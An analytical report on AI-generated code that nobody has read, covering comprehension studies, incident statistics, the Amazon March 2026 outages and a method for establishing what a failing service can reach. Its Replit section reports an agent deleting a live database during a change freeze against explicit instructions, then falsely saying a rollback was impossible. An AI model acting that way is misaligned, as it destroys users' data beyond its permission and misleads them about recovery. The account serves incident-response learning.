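Scores seem to have depended heavily on how people used the assistant. Four participants had it write everything, and they averaged 39%. Two others also had it write the code but then asked questions until they understood the result, and they averaged 86%. The groups are tiny, and people chose their own way of working, so the two who scored higher may simply have been more curious programmers. But both groups handed in much the same kind of work, so a merge record could not have revealed the difference in understanding, while a few questions could.

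The experiment has limits as evidence about code review. The quiz covered the library, not the participants' own programs, and they took it straight after the tasks. They used GPT-4o, an old model, through a chat window. Shen and Tamkin expect a greater loss of knowledge with coding agents, which need less thought from the user, but they didn't test any. Tamkin works for Anthropic and Shen did the work in its fellowship programme, but the result runs against the company's commercial interest because it sells coding tools.

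Reading code with an AI system's help is closer to what a reviewer does, but the one experiment on it covered here was less conclusive. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (White, Rose and colleagues, 2026), 20 computer science students read six pieces of Java, each between about 30 and 70 lines long, and could ask Google's Gemini for help with three of them. They then answered four multiple-choice questions on each piece without AI, with the code still on screen. They averaged 3.22 out of 4 when they had read with AI and 3.23 when they had not.

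These scores don't prove that AI help is harmless, because the quiz was too easy to reveal much of a difference in either direction. The students got every question right on about half the pieces of code. To avoid the same mistake, a team that writes its own questions should try them out first and drop any that nearly everybody gets right.

White and colleagues also fitted each student with a vibrating motor and timed how quickly they pressed a button in response, since people react more slowly when they are thinking hard. Reactions were 11.2% slower with AI, but the students didn't rate the work as any harder. So they misjudged their own effort, though this doesn't show that they misjudged how much they had understood. About a quarter said they had relied on the AI's explanations instead of reading the code, and one said they had "missed a lot of vital information" that way. A reviewer who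 does this could explain a change fluently but repeat any errors in the AI's explanation, so the questioner needs answers taken from the code itself.

### Which test best predicts help in an incident

The explanation test is probably the best guide to who will be useful in an incident, because it covers what responders need to know about a particular piece of code. A team whose reviewers catch 80% of planted faults should have fewer incidents, but that score doesn't show whether anyone understands the job that has just failed. An expert's second reading of a sample of changes helps when one of those changes fails, if the expert is available.

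That argument is based on what the tests measure. None of the studies above compared people's scores with how quickly they later restored a service. A good explanation also isn't evidence that the code works, since the payments engineer understood the nightly job even though it was faulty.

Given Shen and Tamkin's result on debugging, a team should also set a practical task, such as breaking a copy of the system and timing how long whoever is on call takes to find the cause and stop the damage. This takes more work than asking three questions, so it only makes sense for systems whose failure would be expensive. The team should keep the times and the explanation scores and compare them with what happens in real incidents. A team with only a handful of incidents a year will need a long time to learn whether either test predicts how those incidents go.

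## What unread code does to incidents

Code that nobody has read could fail more often, and its failures could take longer to fix. A team needs to know which is happening, because better checks before the merge can make failures less frequent, but fixing them faster requires people who can explain the code or a way to restore service without them. Most published figures are about how often code fails. Nearly all of them compare generated code with handwritten code, or heavy AI use with light use, and few researchers have recorded whether anybody read the code that failed.

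### What engineering leaders report

Undo, which sells debugging tools, surveyed 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies in July and August 2026. Of these, 81% said their organisation had suffered an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *AI code causes real world production outages*). Qodo, which sells code review tools, reports in *The AI Coding Paradox* that 89% of organisations have had an AI-related incident, based on a survey of 500 US engineers and leaders.

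These figures are a very weak measure of risk, because one such incident is enough for a company to be counted. If a company has ten incidents in six months and each has a 15% chance of involving generated code, the chance that at least one does is 80%. Sonar's respondents estimated that AI had written or helped to write 42% of the code they committed. A company where such code was involved in only 15% of incidents would therefore have a good record with it, but would probably still be among Undo's 81%.

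Leaders in Undo's survey also estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reached production before engineering teams had fully understood it. This is closer to a measure of unread code, but leaders may not know what their engineers understood. Full understanding is also a demanding standard, and the estimate would be more useful alongside a comparable figure for handwritten code.

In New Relic's *The 2026 State of AI Coding Report* (2026), 78% of surveyed technology leaders report more incidents once AI-generated code ships, and 62% say their teams ship it without checking it line by line. Help Net Security adds that, in the same study, AI-generated code introduced nearly twice as many critical runtime issues as peer-reviewed human code.

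The human code in that comparison had been reviewed, while much of the generated code had not been read closely, so the doubling could come from who wrote the code, how closely it was read, or both. New Relic, which sells products for monitoring software in production, concludes that faults in generated code show up only in production. One could as easily conclude that the teams should have read more of the code.

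### What the records show

Faros' *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026) analyses about two years of company records covering 22,000 developers on more than 4,000 teams. Faros sells a platform that tracks engineering teams' work. It compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI adoption with its two quarters of highest adoption. Faros reports that incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% and monthly incidents by 57.9%.

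The 57.9% rise in incidents is hard to reconcile with the 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request. If both figures described the same teams, the number of pull requests would have fallen by more than half, yet Faros also reports that each developer merged 16.2% more of them. With that increase, incidents per pull request would have risen by only about 36%. The figures may come from different groups of teams, since Faros needed data from only six companies to report a measure. They may also be averages of each team's percentage change, in which case a team that went from one incident to five would count as a 400% rise. The 242.7% is therefore a poor guide to what any particular company should expect.

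Some of the rise may have little to do with code quality. The average pull request grew by 51.3%, so each one contained more code that could fail. A team's highest-adoption quarters are also likely to be its most recent, so the comparison includes the effects of whatever else changed over two years, such as layoffs or more thorough recording of incidents. Faros found that 31.3% more pull requests were merged without any review. That is consistent with unread code causing incidents, but it doesn't show that the unreviewed changes were the ones that failed.

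Faros' figures are also worth checking at the source. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, sensibly warns that Faros has a commercial interest, but misreports its 54% rise in bugs per developer as a defect rate that went "from 9% to 54%".

DORA, a Google research programme that surveys software teams, reached a milder conclusion. *How AI Changes DevOps Performance* (Alenezi, 2026) summarises two of its reports. In 2024, a 25% increase in AI adoption was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of software delivery. In 2025, with about 5,000 respondents, adoption was associated with faster delivery but still with lower stability. DORA's 2025 report argued that AI amplifies a team's existing strengths and weaknesses, which suggests that well-run teams should suffer less. Faros disputes this because, in its data, teams with mature engineering practices deteriorated as much as the rest.

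Alenezi's own computer simulation suggests how both could be right. It compared two software teams, one with strong tests, spare reviewers and frequent releases, and one without. When AI wrote three-quarters of the changes, the share of releases that failed rose from 23.5% to 31.4% on the weaker team and from 1.8% to 3.2% on the stronger. The increase was much larger in percentage points on the weaker team, but the stronger team had the larger relative increase. Faros reports percentage changes, so a strong team could look unprotected in its data and still have many fewer extra failures.

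In the simulation, the largest single cause of the rise was volume. Developers wrote changes faster, so each release carried more of them and more releases contained at least one fault. A company can therefore have more incidents even if each generated change is as safe as a handwritten one.

### Google's production code

The best evidence that AI-generated code need not fail more often comes from Google. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (Tran, Lewis and colleagues, 2026) studied code written there between April 2025 and April 2026. As developers work, Google's tools record which bytes an AI produced. By the end of the period, 60% of C++ changes were mostly AI-generated.

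The generated changes failed to build about 1.3 times as often as the handwritten ones, but developers reverted them (removed them after acceptance) only about 0.9 times as often. The generated changes were larger, with a median of 89 lines against 33, so one might have expected more reverts.

Reviewers seem to have worked hard for this result. They raised 1.92 times as many objections that had to be resolved before a generated change could go in, and wrote 1.39 times as many comments. Tran and colleagues conclude that automated checks and human reviewers caught the serious errors before or during deployment. That is plausible, but Google reviews code centrally and the study has no comparison group of unread changes, so the study can't show how many of those errors would have reached production without reviewers.

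A low revert rate does not necessarily mean a low incident rate. Engineers often fix a faulty change with another change instead of reverting it, and they may be particularly reluctant to revert one that other code already depends on. The generated changes also contained a higher share of new code, some of which may not yet have been in heavy use, and the revert and build figures are not adjusted for such differences. Google sells AI coding tools and so benefits from a reassuring result, though the paper also reports an unwelcome one. Over the year, the computing cost of functions written mostly by AI grew about 5% more than that of human-written ones, and their memory use grew about 8% more.

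The Google study and the vendors' figures together suggest that generated code arrives with more faults, and that how many of them become incidents depends on the company's checks. This is an inference from very different companies, since none of these studies compared read and unread changes within one company.

### Which part of a recovery gets longer

Alenezi's simulation splits time to recovery into detection, diagnosis and repair, and lets generated code affect mainly the diagnosis. Its rule for the average diagnosis time is:

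base time × (1 + 0.1 × number of other changes in the release) × 1.4 if generated code caused the failure × (1 − 0.4 × use of AI in diagnosis)

AI use ranges from 0 to 1. The weaker team has a base time of four hours and rarely releases, so a typical release contains about 11 changes. The ten other changes double the diagnosis time, because any of them could have caused the incident. The table shows the average recovery time calculated from these settings, with the number of changes held at 11.

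| Part of the recovery | Handwritten cause | Generated cause | Generated cause, full use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | 1.0 hour | 1.0 hour | 1.0 hour |
| Diagnosis | 8.0 hours | 11.2 hours | 6.7 hours |
| Repair | 1.5 hours | 1.5 hours | 0.9 hours |
| Total | 10.5 hours | 13.7 hours | 8.6 hours |

In the full simulation, with three-quarters of changes AI-generated, recovery took 45% longer on the weaker team and 24% longer on the stronger. Part of the delay came from larger releases. When Alenezi held the number of changes constant, the increases were 26% and 20%. Adding AI agents to help with operations more than made up for the delay. The weaker team's median recovery time fell to 7.7 hours, compared with 8.9 hours with no AI.

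Alenezi acknowledges that the 40% penalty for generated code is an assumption that nobody has measured. Alenezi tested 600 sets of assumptions but varied the penalty only between 0 and 80%, so generated code could never be easier to diagnose than handwritten code. That range favoured the finding that generated code lengthened recovery under at least 94% of the sets. In the simulation, AI assistance always cut diagnosis time by between 10% and 60%, so it could never slow diagnosis by misleading someone. The simulation also doesn't account for whether a person had read the code. A developer who has studied an agent's change may find a fault in it faster than in a colleague's change that she has never seen.

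The three-part division is still useful because it helps show where understanding the code matters. Detection depends mostly on monitoring and customer complaints, though understanding can help a little. An engineer who knew that the ticket company's nightly job could delete paid baskets might have set an alarm for it. Of the three parts, diagnosis depends most on understanding the code.

Repair depends on whether the team can undo the change. If a release goes wrong within minutes, engineers can often restore the previous version before anybody knows the cause, so unread code need not delay recovery. The simulation leaves this out because its teams always finish the diagnosis before starting repairs. But undoing a release won't bring back deleted tickets, and it is harder when a fault surfaces weeks later and other changes have been built on top. In both cases, somebody has to work out what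 the code did, and a missing explanation would do the most harm. Alenezi's recovery times exclude the faults that surface late.

### Diagnosing code that nobody understands

Some engineers describe taking this risk knowingly. For *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 people at 12 organisations who build AI agents for software engineering, then surveyed 80 more. One participant said a week's commits used to total a few hundred lines but could now reach 10,000 or 20,000, and that people had started to give up reading them. Another knew there was "a landmine in the AI-generated code" but felt unable to stop and look for it.

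The interviewees' accounts also suggest why diagnosis might take longer. One engineer found the same thousand lines in two places, and a function that nothing called. The old implementation was still there, so readers had to understand both versions. During an incident, a responder could spend an hour on code that never runs. Handwritten systems contain such leftovers too. The interviewees all build agents, mostly at large technology companies, so their experience may not be typical.

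Some people who can't understand the code hand the problem back to an AI. One interviewee described giving the agent the bug, asking it to find and fix the cause, and then running the tests. In a survey by Lyu and colleagues, 53.9% of respondents rated returning maintenance to AI as effective, the lowest score of the 12 practices in the study.

Limited field evidence suggests that AI can speed up recovery. Alenezi cites a study by Gunawan and colleagues in which one team's recovery time fell from 4.2 to 2.8 hours after it adopted an AI-supported delivery process. The study covered only 42 changes, and its reported failure rates imply that at most about six of them failed.

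However, 93% of the leaders in Undo's survey said that an AI hallucination had led to a wrong root-cause diagnosis. Like the 81%, this figure counts anyone who has seen it happen once, so it doesn't measure how often AI is wrong. Undo also has an incentive to publish it, because the company sells a rival way of finding causes. The figure still shows that AI diagnosis can waste time as well as save it, a possibility that Alenezi's simulation excludes.

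Whether AI diagnosis saves time depends on how quickly someone notices a wrong answer. Suppose a correct diagnosis saves four hours and a wrong one wastes eight by sending the team after the wrong cause. AI then saves time on average only if it is wrong less than a third of the time. If a responder who knows the code can dismiss a wrong answer within an hour, AI saves time even if it is wrong three times out of four. Teams that understand their code least need AI diagnosis most, but they also lose the most time when it is wrong.

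AI-written repairs need checking too. *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds* (Knowles, 2026) describes a survey of 200 operations leaders by Lightrun, another seller of debugging tools. In the survey, 88% of companies needed two or three manual redeployments to confirm that an AI-generated fix worked in production. This result would be more informative with a comparable figure for handwritten fixes, which often need more than one attempt too.

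Reading AI-generated code before accepting it may not be enough to prevent a slow diagnosis. *Epistemological Debt* (Ginac, 2026) gives the example of an engineer who built a payment service's retry logic three years ago and knows it better than anyone. Over six months, AI-generated changes rework it. She reviews and approves each one, and all the tests pass. Then customers are charged twice. She goes straight to the check she designed to stop duplicate payments and finds that it works. One of the changes had moved the step that creates each payment's identifying key, so every retry now gets a new key and looks like a new payment.

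Ginac made up this example to illustrate a theory that approving a change doesn't update a reviewer's picture of the system the way working out the change would. If that is right, the engineer's expertise could briefly make things worse, because she would confidently search the wrong place. However, Bacchelli and Bird's interviewees said they learned from reviewing. Perhaps reviewers learn enough to recognise a change when somebody points it out, but not always enough to suspect it unprompted.

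### A test of whether unread code slows recovery

None of the studies described here compares recovery times for reviewed and unreviewed generated code. A closely related prediction is that organisations that rely more on AI will take longer to diagnose failures that no responder understands, but will not take longer to detect them. Ginac proposes a design for testing this prediction and notes that no study has yet used it.

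Before any incident, researchers would record how much of each part of a system AI had generated and test the system's maintainers without AI. Each person would explain how a part of the system behaves, predict the effect of a change and find a planted fault. After an incident, the researchers would check whether any responder had shown in these tests that they understood the part that failed. They would then use the postmortem, the written review that follows an incident, to find how long it took to get from detection to diagnosis.

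The early test matters because people can't reliably say afterwards what they knew before. Ginac also wants to distinguish missing knowledge from inattention. If a maintainer fails the test but passes once told to check carefully, she had the knowledge but wasn't using it.

Complicated systems, poor monitoring, staff turnover, inexperience and severe incidents also lengthen diagnosis, so Ginac would compare organisations that are similar in these respects. Any of three results would count against the theory: heavy and light users of AI understand their systems equally well, they differ in understanding but diagnose unfamiliar failures equally fast, or other differences between them explain the whole delay.

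The design sorts organisations by their use of AI. To show how reading code affects incidents, it would also need data on whether a person had read the change that failed. A company that keeps provenance and review records would already have part of this data. It could then compare read and unread generated changes within the same system, which would remove many of the differences between organisations from the comparison.

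### Tracing a quarter's incidents

Suppose a payroll company merged 1,000 changes last quarter, 600 of them AI-generated. Its engineers traced each of the quarter's 40 incidents to a single change, and 24 of those changes were AI-generated. Generated and human-written changes therefore failed at the same rate, 4%. A manager who hears that AI code caused 60% of the incidents may want to restrict it if they don't know that AI also wrote 60% of the changes.

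| Changes | Number | Incidents | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 400 | 16 | 4% |
| Generated | 600 | 24 | 4% |
| Generated and reviewed | 400 | 10 | 2.5% |
| Generated and not reviewed | 200 | 14 | 7% |

The last two rows divide the generated changes by whether anyone reviewed them. The unreviewed ones failed almost three times as often. Chance alone would produce a gap this wide in only one or two quarters out of a hundred, but the data are consistent with a true gap of anywhere from about one to eight percentage points. If review accounts for the whole gap, reviewing the 200 unreviewed changes would have reduced their incidents from 14 to about 5.

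The lack of review may not explain any of the difference in incidents. Suppose large changes cause incidents 10% of the time and small ones 2%, whether or not anyone reviews them. If only 25 of the 400 reviewed changes were large, the company should expect ten incidents among them. If 125 of the 200 unreviewed changes were large, because reviewers gave up on them, it should expect 14. These match the numbers in the table, even though review had no effect in this example. To find out whether review reduces incidents, the company has to compare large reviewed changes with large unreviewed ones, and small with small.

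Urgency could also make skipping review look more harmful than it is. Engineers often skip review when they are rushing to fix something that has broken, and rushed changes to an unstable system may fail more often even when somebody reads them. A team under pressure may also test less in addition to skipping reviews.

Other differences between reviewed and unreviewed changes could hide a real benefit of review. Agarwal and colleagues found that projects skipped review most often for changes to tests, which rarely cause incidents by themselves. If the payroll company does the same, its unreviewed changes are safer to begin with, and 7% understates what would happen if it stopped reviewing the rest.

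The count of incidents can be biased too. Investigators who know that nobody reviewed a change may blame it too readily, particularly if an incident has several causes, so whoever decides which change caused the incident shouldn't know which ones were reviewed. The company should also count incidents over the same period for every change, say the 60 days after release, because a change merged in the last week of the quarter has had little time to cause one.

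One difference between the groups is a benefit of review, not a distortion, so the company shouldn't adjust for it. Reviewers reject some bad changes and have others corrected, which makes the surviving changes better than the ones submitted.

The payroll company could also compare how long the incidents lasted, but 10 incidents in one group and 14 in the other are too few because diagnosis times vary so much. If they vary as much as Alenezi assumes, unread code would have to take roughly twice as long to diagnose for the company to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. To detect a 40% increase in diagnosis time, it would need between 60 and 70 incidents in each group, which would take more than a year and a half at this rate. Most companies could answer the question sooner by pooling their records. Alenezi estimates that detecting even the effect of AI on failure rates, about four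 percentage points, would require observing some 50 teams for a year.

### Amazon's outages of March 2026

Amazon's shopping site had four high-severity incidents in one week in March 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026). The longest one publicly described was on 5 March, when the site and app were down for about six hours. Ginac notes that Amazon attributed that outage to a software deployment.

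The Financial Times obtained an internal Amazon briefing that described a "trend of incidents" with a wide impact and linked it to "Gen-AI assisted changes", according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The briefing listed several causes, including new uses of generative AI for which Amazon had not yet fully established safeguards. The newspaper reported that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior engineer's approval for every AI-assisted change.

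Amazon disputes most of this in a published reply. It says that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon also says that reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools are false, and that the Financial Times corrected some of its initial claims.

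The two accounts partly concern different things. An engineer who follows an AI's bad advice and types the change herself has made an "AI-assisted change" without using any AI-written code. The accounts still conflict on how many incidents involved AI, unless the trend in the briefing covers a longer period than the week Amazon discusses. Amazon's statement is also a little strained, since Amazon calls the cause of the one AI-related incident "unrelated to AI" and then describes an engineer acting on an AI tool's mistake. Amazon seems to mean that the real failure lay in systems that let one person's error spread so far.

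Both sides' claims need some caution. Amazon sells AI coding tools and, according to Ginac, had told its engineers in November 2025 to prefer its in-house tool, Kiro. The briefing carries some weight because people inside the company wrote it before the newspaper's report, but the public has seen only a few phrases from it. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* also reports a rival explanation from several Amazon engineers, who blamed job cuts for a rise in urgent incidents, though Amazon disputed that too.

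The payroll company's method can't settle the matter, because Amazon has not published how many changes the retail teams made that week, how many were AI-generated, or how many a second person had read. By Amazon's account, a person wrote the change behind the one AI-related incident, so a record of which code was generated would have missed it. A company that wants to count such cases has to ask in its postmortems what advice the engineer relied on.

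Ginac also points out that the dispute is about whether AI wrote the code, not whether the engineers understood it. The public record contains nothing about whether they understood it, and it doesn't show that unread code caused or prolonged the March outages.

In a separate, earlier incident at Amazon, in December 2025, a single service for viewing cloud costs was interrupted in one region. Press reports blamed Kiro. Amazon attributed the interruption to an engineer's mistake in setting up access permissions, and said it had since made peer review mandatory for access to production. That rule covers access to live systems and is different from the reported sign-off on AI-assisted code, which Amazon denies. If the press account is right, an agent caused the interruption by taking an action it was allowed to take, and reading its code would not have prevented it.

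No one has publicly linked the November 2026 failures at Microsoft and the US Federal Aviation Administration to AI, so they do not yet count as evidence here.

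## Establishing what an affected system can do

Responders often need to know what a failing system can do before they know why it failed. If nobody on the team understands the code, they have to work this out from permissions, logs and settings, and then read the code while customers wait.

Nelson and colleagues set out what a response should achieve but give no technical steps for establishing what an affected system can do, because such steps change too often and differ too much between organisations. They note that recovery now often takes weeks or months, whereas it usually took a day or two when the previous edition of their guide appeared in 2012.

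### The parts of reach

"What can this system do?" is too broad a question to answer under pressure. A responder can split it into six smaller questions and look up many of the answers without reading any code.

Suppose a coding agent wrote a ticket company's refund service, and nobody has read the code. One morning a customer reports that the refund page showed her another person's bank details.

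| Question | Where to look | The refund service |
|---|---|---|
| Which identities and permissions does it hold? | Database permissions, cloud roles, stored keys and passwords | A database account, and keys for the payment provider and the email service |
| What data does it read and write? | Query logs, table definitions | Orders, refunds and bank details, among others |
| Whom does it contact? | Firewall rules, records of network traffic | The payment provider and the email service |
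| What can it trigger or delete? | Message queues, schedulers, automatic database rules | Pays out money, cancels tickets |
| What does it depend on? | Settings, lists of installed packages | The orders database and a currency converter |
| Who can reach it? | Network and login settings | Any customer with an account, and the support staff |

A service's reach doesn't include what it depends on or who can access it. A responder still needs to know both, because the trouble may have come in through either one. Knowing them also helps her predict who will notice when she switches the service off.

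A service can cause actions that its own permissions don't allow. For example, a refund service may have no permission to put seats back on sale, but it may send messages to a booking system that has that permission and acts on every message it receives. A responder should therefore check what the service can trigger in other systems, as well as listing its own permissions. She should also look for stored passwords, because a service that can read another system's password can do whatever that password allows.

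### What the system should do, did and could do

During an incident, people asked what a system can do often say what somebody meant it to do. "It only handles refunds", for example, describes the specification. The specification helps responders recognise abnormal behaviour, but it doesn't limit what the service can do, and if a customer has complained, the complaint already shows that the service isn't behaving as intended. With generated code, the specification may be one sentence that a developer typed, and it may be recorded only in session transcripts.

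Logs show what the system did, for example that the service read the bank details table. For a missing entry to be good evidence that the service didn't read a table, the log must cover the whole period and record reads as well as changes, and an attacker must have had no way to edit it. Many databases don't record reads by default.

An affected system's code and permissions together determine what it could do. Responders can establish the maximum from its permissions, provided they count the indirect ones, and the minimum from complete logs of what it did. Someone who knows the code can narrow that range, because most programs never use everything their permissions allow.

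### Forty tables, nine or six

The refund service's database account has access to 40 tables. The flaw has been live for 90 days, but the company keeps query logs for only 30, and in those 30 days the service queried six tables. An engineer reads the code and finds that it can query nine, the six in the logs and three that hold gift vouchers, disputed payments and cancelled events, none of which came up in the past month.

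For the 60 days without logs, the company can't know which tables the service touched. It can only set limits on the number:

tables in the logs ≤ tables touched ≤ tables the code can reach ≤ tables the account opens

The service therefore touched between six and nine tables, which leaves three in doubt. Without the engineer, 34 would be in doubt, and since the company couldn't rule out any of them, it would have to treat all 40 as exposed.

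The table follows that difference through the rest of the incident. It assumes that comparing one table with a backup takes two hours.

| | With a reader: 9 tables | Without one: 40 tables |
|---|---|---|
| Containment | Switch off the refund page | Also block the database account, which stops the other programs that share it, including ticket sales |
| Customer notices | The 15,000 people who have asked for refunds | All 600,000 customers |
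| Recovery | 18 hours of comparing tables with a backup | 80 hours |

Containment is easier because the engineer has found the fault as well as the tables. The page looks up bank details by order number and never checks whose order it is. The team can switch off that page without blocking the account. A team that didn't know this couldn't rule out a leaked password, so it would have to block the account and issue a new one.

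Deciding whom to notify is harder. Writing to all 600,000 customers would alarm 585,000 people whose data the service could not have exposed, and some of them might ignore the next warning. But if the engineer has overlooked a table, writing only to the other 15,000 would leave out people who needed to know.

If the team can't tell which tables are sound, it may also decide to restore all 40 from last night's backup, which would erase today's ticket sales. Nelson and colleagues list precision among the factors in choosing a recovery action, using the example of whether to restore only the affected files or everything. A team can choose the narrower option only if it knows what the system affected.

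If the reading took five hours, it saved 62 hours of comparison. But with complete logs for all 90 days, the company could have written its notices without anyone reading the code. Keeping logs for longer is therefore a partial substitute for understanding the code. It helps less with containment, because logs don't show what the service could do next.

### When the code gives the wrong limit

The engineer's figure of nine holds only if the code she read was the only code using those credentials. An attacker can open all 40 tables, whatever the refund code does, if he has copied the password, can make the service run his own commands, or can insert his own text into its database queries. Until the responders know how the data got out, they should assume the attacker could open all 40.

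The figure can also be misleading for more ordinary reasons. The team may have released a dozen versions of the service in 90 days, and the engineer may have read the one that uses the fewest tables. Another program that shares the account may have touched tables that the refund service never uses. Some code also builds table names while it runs, so a search for those names would miss them.

Coding agents are an extreme case because an agent with command-line access writes its commands as it goes, so no existing code limits what it will do. It can do whatever its session's permissions allow, and developers, including many who review code carefully, often grant those permissions without a close look. As Jarmak points out, a warning in the prompt removes none of an agent's effective capabilities.

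### Replit's deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software entrepreneurs' community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit, whose agent writes and runs software from plain-language requests. During a freeze on all changes, the agent deleted the application's live database, which held data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies, according to Fortune (2025).

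heise's *Artificial intelligence* reports that the project included a file instructing the agent to make no changes without explicit permission. But by SaaStr's account, the agent had direct access to the live database during development sessions. Anyone who judged what it could do from the instructions would have concluded that it could change nothing.

The agent then wrongly told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database and that a rollback was impossible. The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user’s production database* (2025) quotes his post of 19 July: "It turns out Replit was wrong, and the rollback did work."

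Both parties confirm the deletion. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the agent had deleted production data, which he called "unacceptable". The evidence for the agent's false statement about recovery comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots. Fortune says Lemkin recovered the data manually, while heise says he could import a backup. Lemkin's own post is the better source on how he recovered it. The post is consistent with Replit's documentation at the time, which The Stack reports as saying that a rollback also reversed database changes.

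Nobody outside the company can tell why the agent got this wrong. It wrote that it had "panicked", and SaaStr accuses it of trying to conceal the deletion, but an agent's later account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause. Whatever the cause, Lemkin could have found the answer in the documentation and tested it without relying on the agent. He told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement.

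A responder who remembered that episode and relied on the same rollback today would also be wrong. According to Replit's current documentation, rolling back to a checkpoint never changes the production database. That database has its own restore function, which by default can return it to any second in the past seven days. After restoring it to an earlier point, a user can go back further but not forward again, so a responder should copy the damaged data before restoring.

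A checkpoint rollback returns the agent's memory to its earlier state, along with the files and the development database. A team that rolls back to repair the damage may therefore lose part of the record of how it happened.

### An order of work for code nobody knows

When nobody knows the code, responders should limit the system's permissions before trying to understand the code, because reading it takes hours and the system could do more damage in the meantime. They should first save a copy of the current permissions, which takes a minute and shows the most the system could have done so far. Then they can block the database account or make it read-only, and cut off outgoing traffic. They should leave the machine running if they can, because a restart may wipe evidence in its memory.

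Someone on call at night needs the authority to disconnect or shut down an affected system, and Nelson and colleagues say the incident policy should state which roles have it. They also suggest considering how long each containment measure should last, such as a few hours for an emergency workaround and two weeks for a temporary one. Without an end date, a block that stops ticket sales can stay in place after it is no longer needed.

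Some security teams let an attacker continue inside a sandbox, an isolated environment, to gather evidence. Nelson and colleagues warn that delaying the effort to stop the attacker can be dangerous, and they advise teams to consult their lawyers first. The delay is particularly risky with code nobody has read, because the team can't tell what else the attacker might reach.

The next job is to preserve the evidence. Query logs and traffic records may expire within days, so responders should copy them somewhere the affected credentials can't write. They also need the exact version of the code that was running, its settings, and the transcripts of any agent that wrote the code or worked on the system. Nelson and colleagues advise responders to record their own actions too, and protect those records from alteration. Otherwise someone may later mistake an error that a responder caused for part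 of the incident.

Once the evidence is safe, the team can use configuration and traffic records to work out what the affected service can reach. One person lists what each credential gives access to and traces every trigger to the system that acts on it. Another uses the past few weeks of traffic records to list every address the service contacted. They then compare the lists. If the service sent data to an address that no setting explains, either an attacker chose the address or the list of permissions is incomplete, and the team needs to investigate both possibilities immediately.

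The engineer reads the code last, because by then she knows what to look for. She can search for every place where it queries the database, contacts another system or deletes something, without having to understand the whole program. She can begin with the tables whose exposure would do the most harm, which in the refund service are those holding bank details, so that she has covered them if she has to stop after two hours.

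The team can then restrict the account to the nine tables on the engineer's list, switch the corrected service back on and watch for refused requests. A refused request for any other table would show that she had missed one. To check the 60 days without query logs, the team could replay the web requests from that period, if it kept them, on a copy of the system running the old code. Outgoing payments and emails would need to be disabled on that copy.

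### Asking an AI system to explain the code

An AI system can read the refund service in minutes and list the tables with an explanation of each. It makes sense to ask one at three in the morning, when there is no author to call. But AI tools can misdiagnose incidents, and the Replit agent was wrong about a system it had been working on for days.

Some wrong answers are much easier to discover than others. If an AI explanation adds a table to the list of what a system might have affected, an engineer can check the line of code it cites. If the explanation rules out access to customer data, she would have to check the whole program to be sure. Responders should therefore use AI explanations freely to widen the list, but be slow to use them to narrow it. The claim that a rollback was impossible looked hard to check, though one attempt was enough to disprove it.

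The logs and permissions provide a quick check on any list of the tables that the code can reach. The list must include the six tables in the logs, unless another program made those queries, and should include none outside the 40 that the account can access. If it fails either condition, the list is wrong or the logs or permissions need rechecking.

An answer that passes the check may still be incomplete. Suppose the AI system has a 10% chance of missing each of the nine tables, independently of the others. The chance that it misses at least one of the six logged tables, and so fails the check, is 1 − 0.9^6, or about 47%. If it passes, the chance that it missed at least one of the three unlogged tables is still 1 − 0.9^3, or about 27%. The real figure is probably higher, because tables that don't appear in the logs tend to belong to rarely used parts of the code, which are easier to overlook.

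It helps to ask an AI system narrow questions about the code. "List every place where this program deletes or overwrites data, with the file and line" produces a list that an engineer can check item by item, while "Is this safe to restart?" tends to produce general reassurance. The engineer should also run an ordinary text search for the table names and for database commands, which won't repeat the AI system's mistakes. Asking a second AI system gives less protection than it seems to, because it may misread confusing code in the same way.

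The AI system should investigate using a copy of the code and logs, without production credentials. If it can change the live system, responders also have to establish what it can do.

### Preparing before the incident

A company can answer the six questions for each service in advance and keep the answers on one page. The page should also list who can switch the service off, how to restore its data and when somebody last checked the entries. For the refund service, such a page would have given the responders most of the information they spent the first hours reconstructing.

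Such pages go out of date, particularly where agents change the code every day. Nelson and colleagues recommend inventories of software and services that update automatically, and suggest that organisations consider automating their maps of network data flows too. They also recommend data inventories that include classifications, owners and locations, which the ticket company could use to find out whose bank details it had exposed. Software can fill in permissions and traffic, but a person has to write down what the service is for and which of its actions are irreversible.

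Narrow permissions are more useful because they still limit access when the page is wrong. If the refund service's account could have opened only ten tables instead of 40, the engineer's reading would have ruled out only one. A company that can't get people to read its generated code can still limit what that code can do, and the limit doesn't depend on anyone's memory.

If the team let the service use only the six tables in the logs, it would fail the next time a customer disputed a payment. It is safer to give the service its own account, allow the tables that the logs and a quick search of the code suggest it needs, and report refused requests to the people on call for the first few months. They then have to avoid restoring full access after the first complaint.

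Restrictions can also make developers more willing to let agents work alone. When Wu and colleagues asked what would persuade developers to give agents more autonomy, in more than half of the responses developers asked for agents that were bounded, observable or reversible. After Lemkin's loss, Masad announced an automatic separation between development and production databases. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent's sessions connect to the development database, so an agent that ignores an instruction in such a session is not connected to the live data.

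Backups need separate permissions. Jarmak describes a database incident in which one failure could affect both the main data and the recovery data, and warns that a recovery procedure can pass its test even if it depends on credentials that a thief could use to destroy the backups. The refund service's credentials should not permit deletion of the backups the company would use to restore it.

A drill shows whether any of this works. Nelson and colleagues rate exercises and tests as a core incident response activity and give them higher priority than inventories and data-flow maps. In the drill, someone other than the author or whoever wrote the page on reach gets the name of a service and a time limit. They answer the six questions, say how they would switch the service off, and restore its data on a copy. The author marks the answers afterwards.

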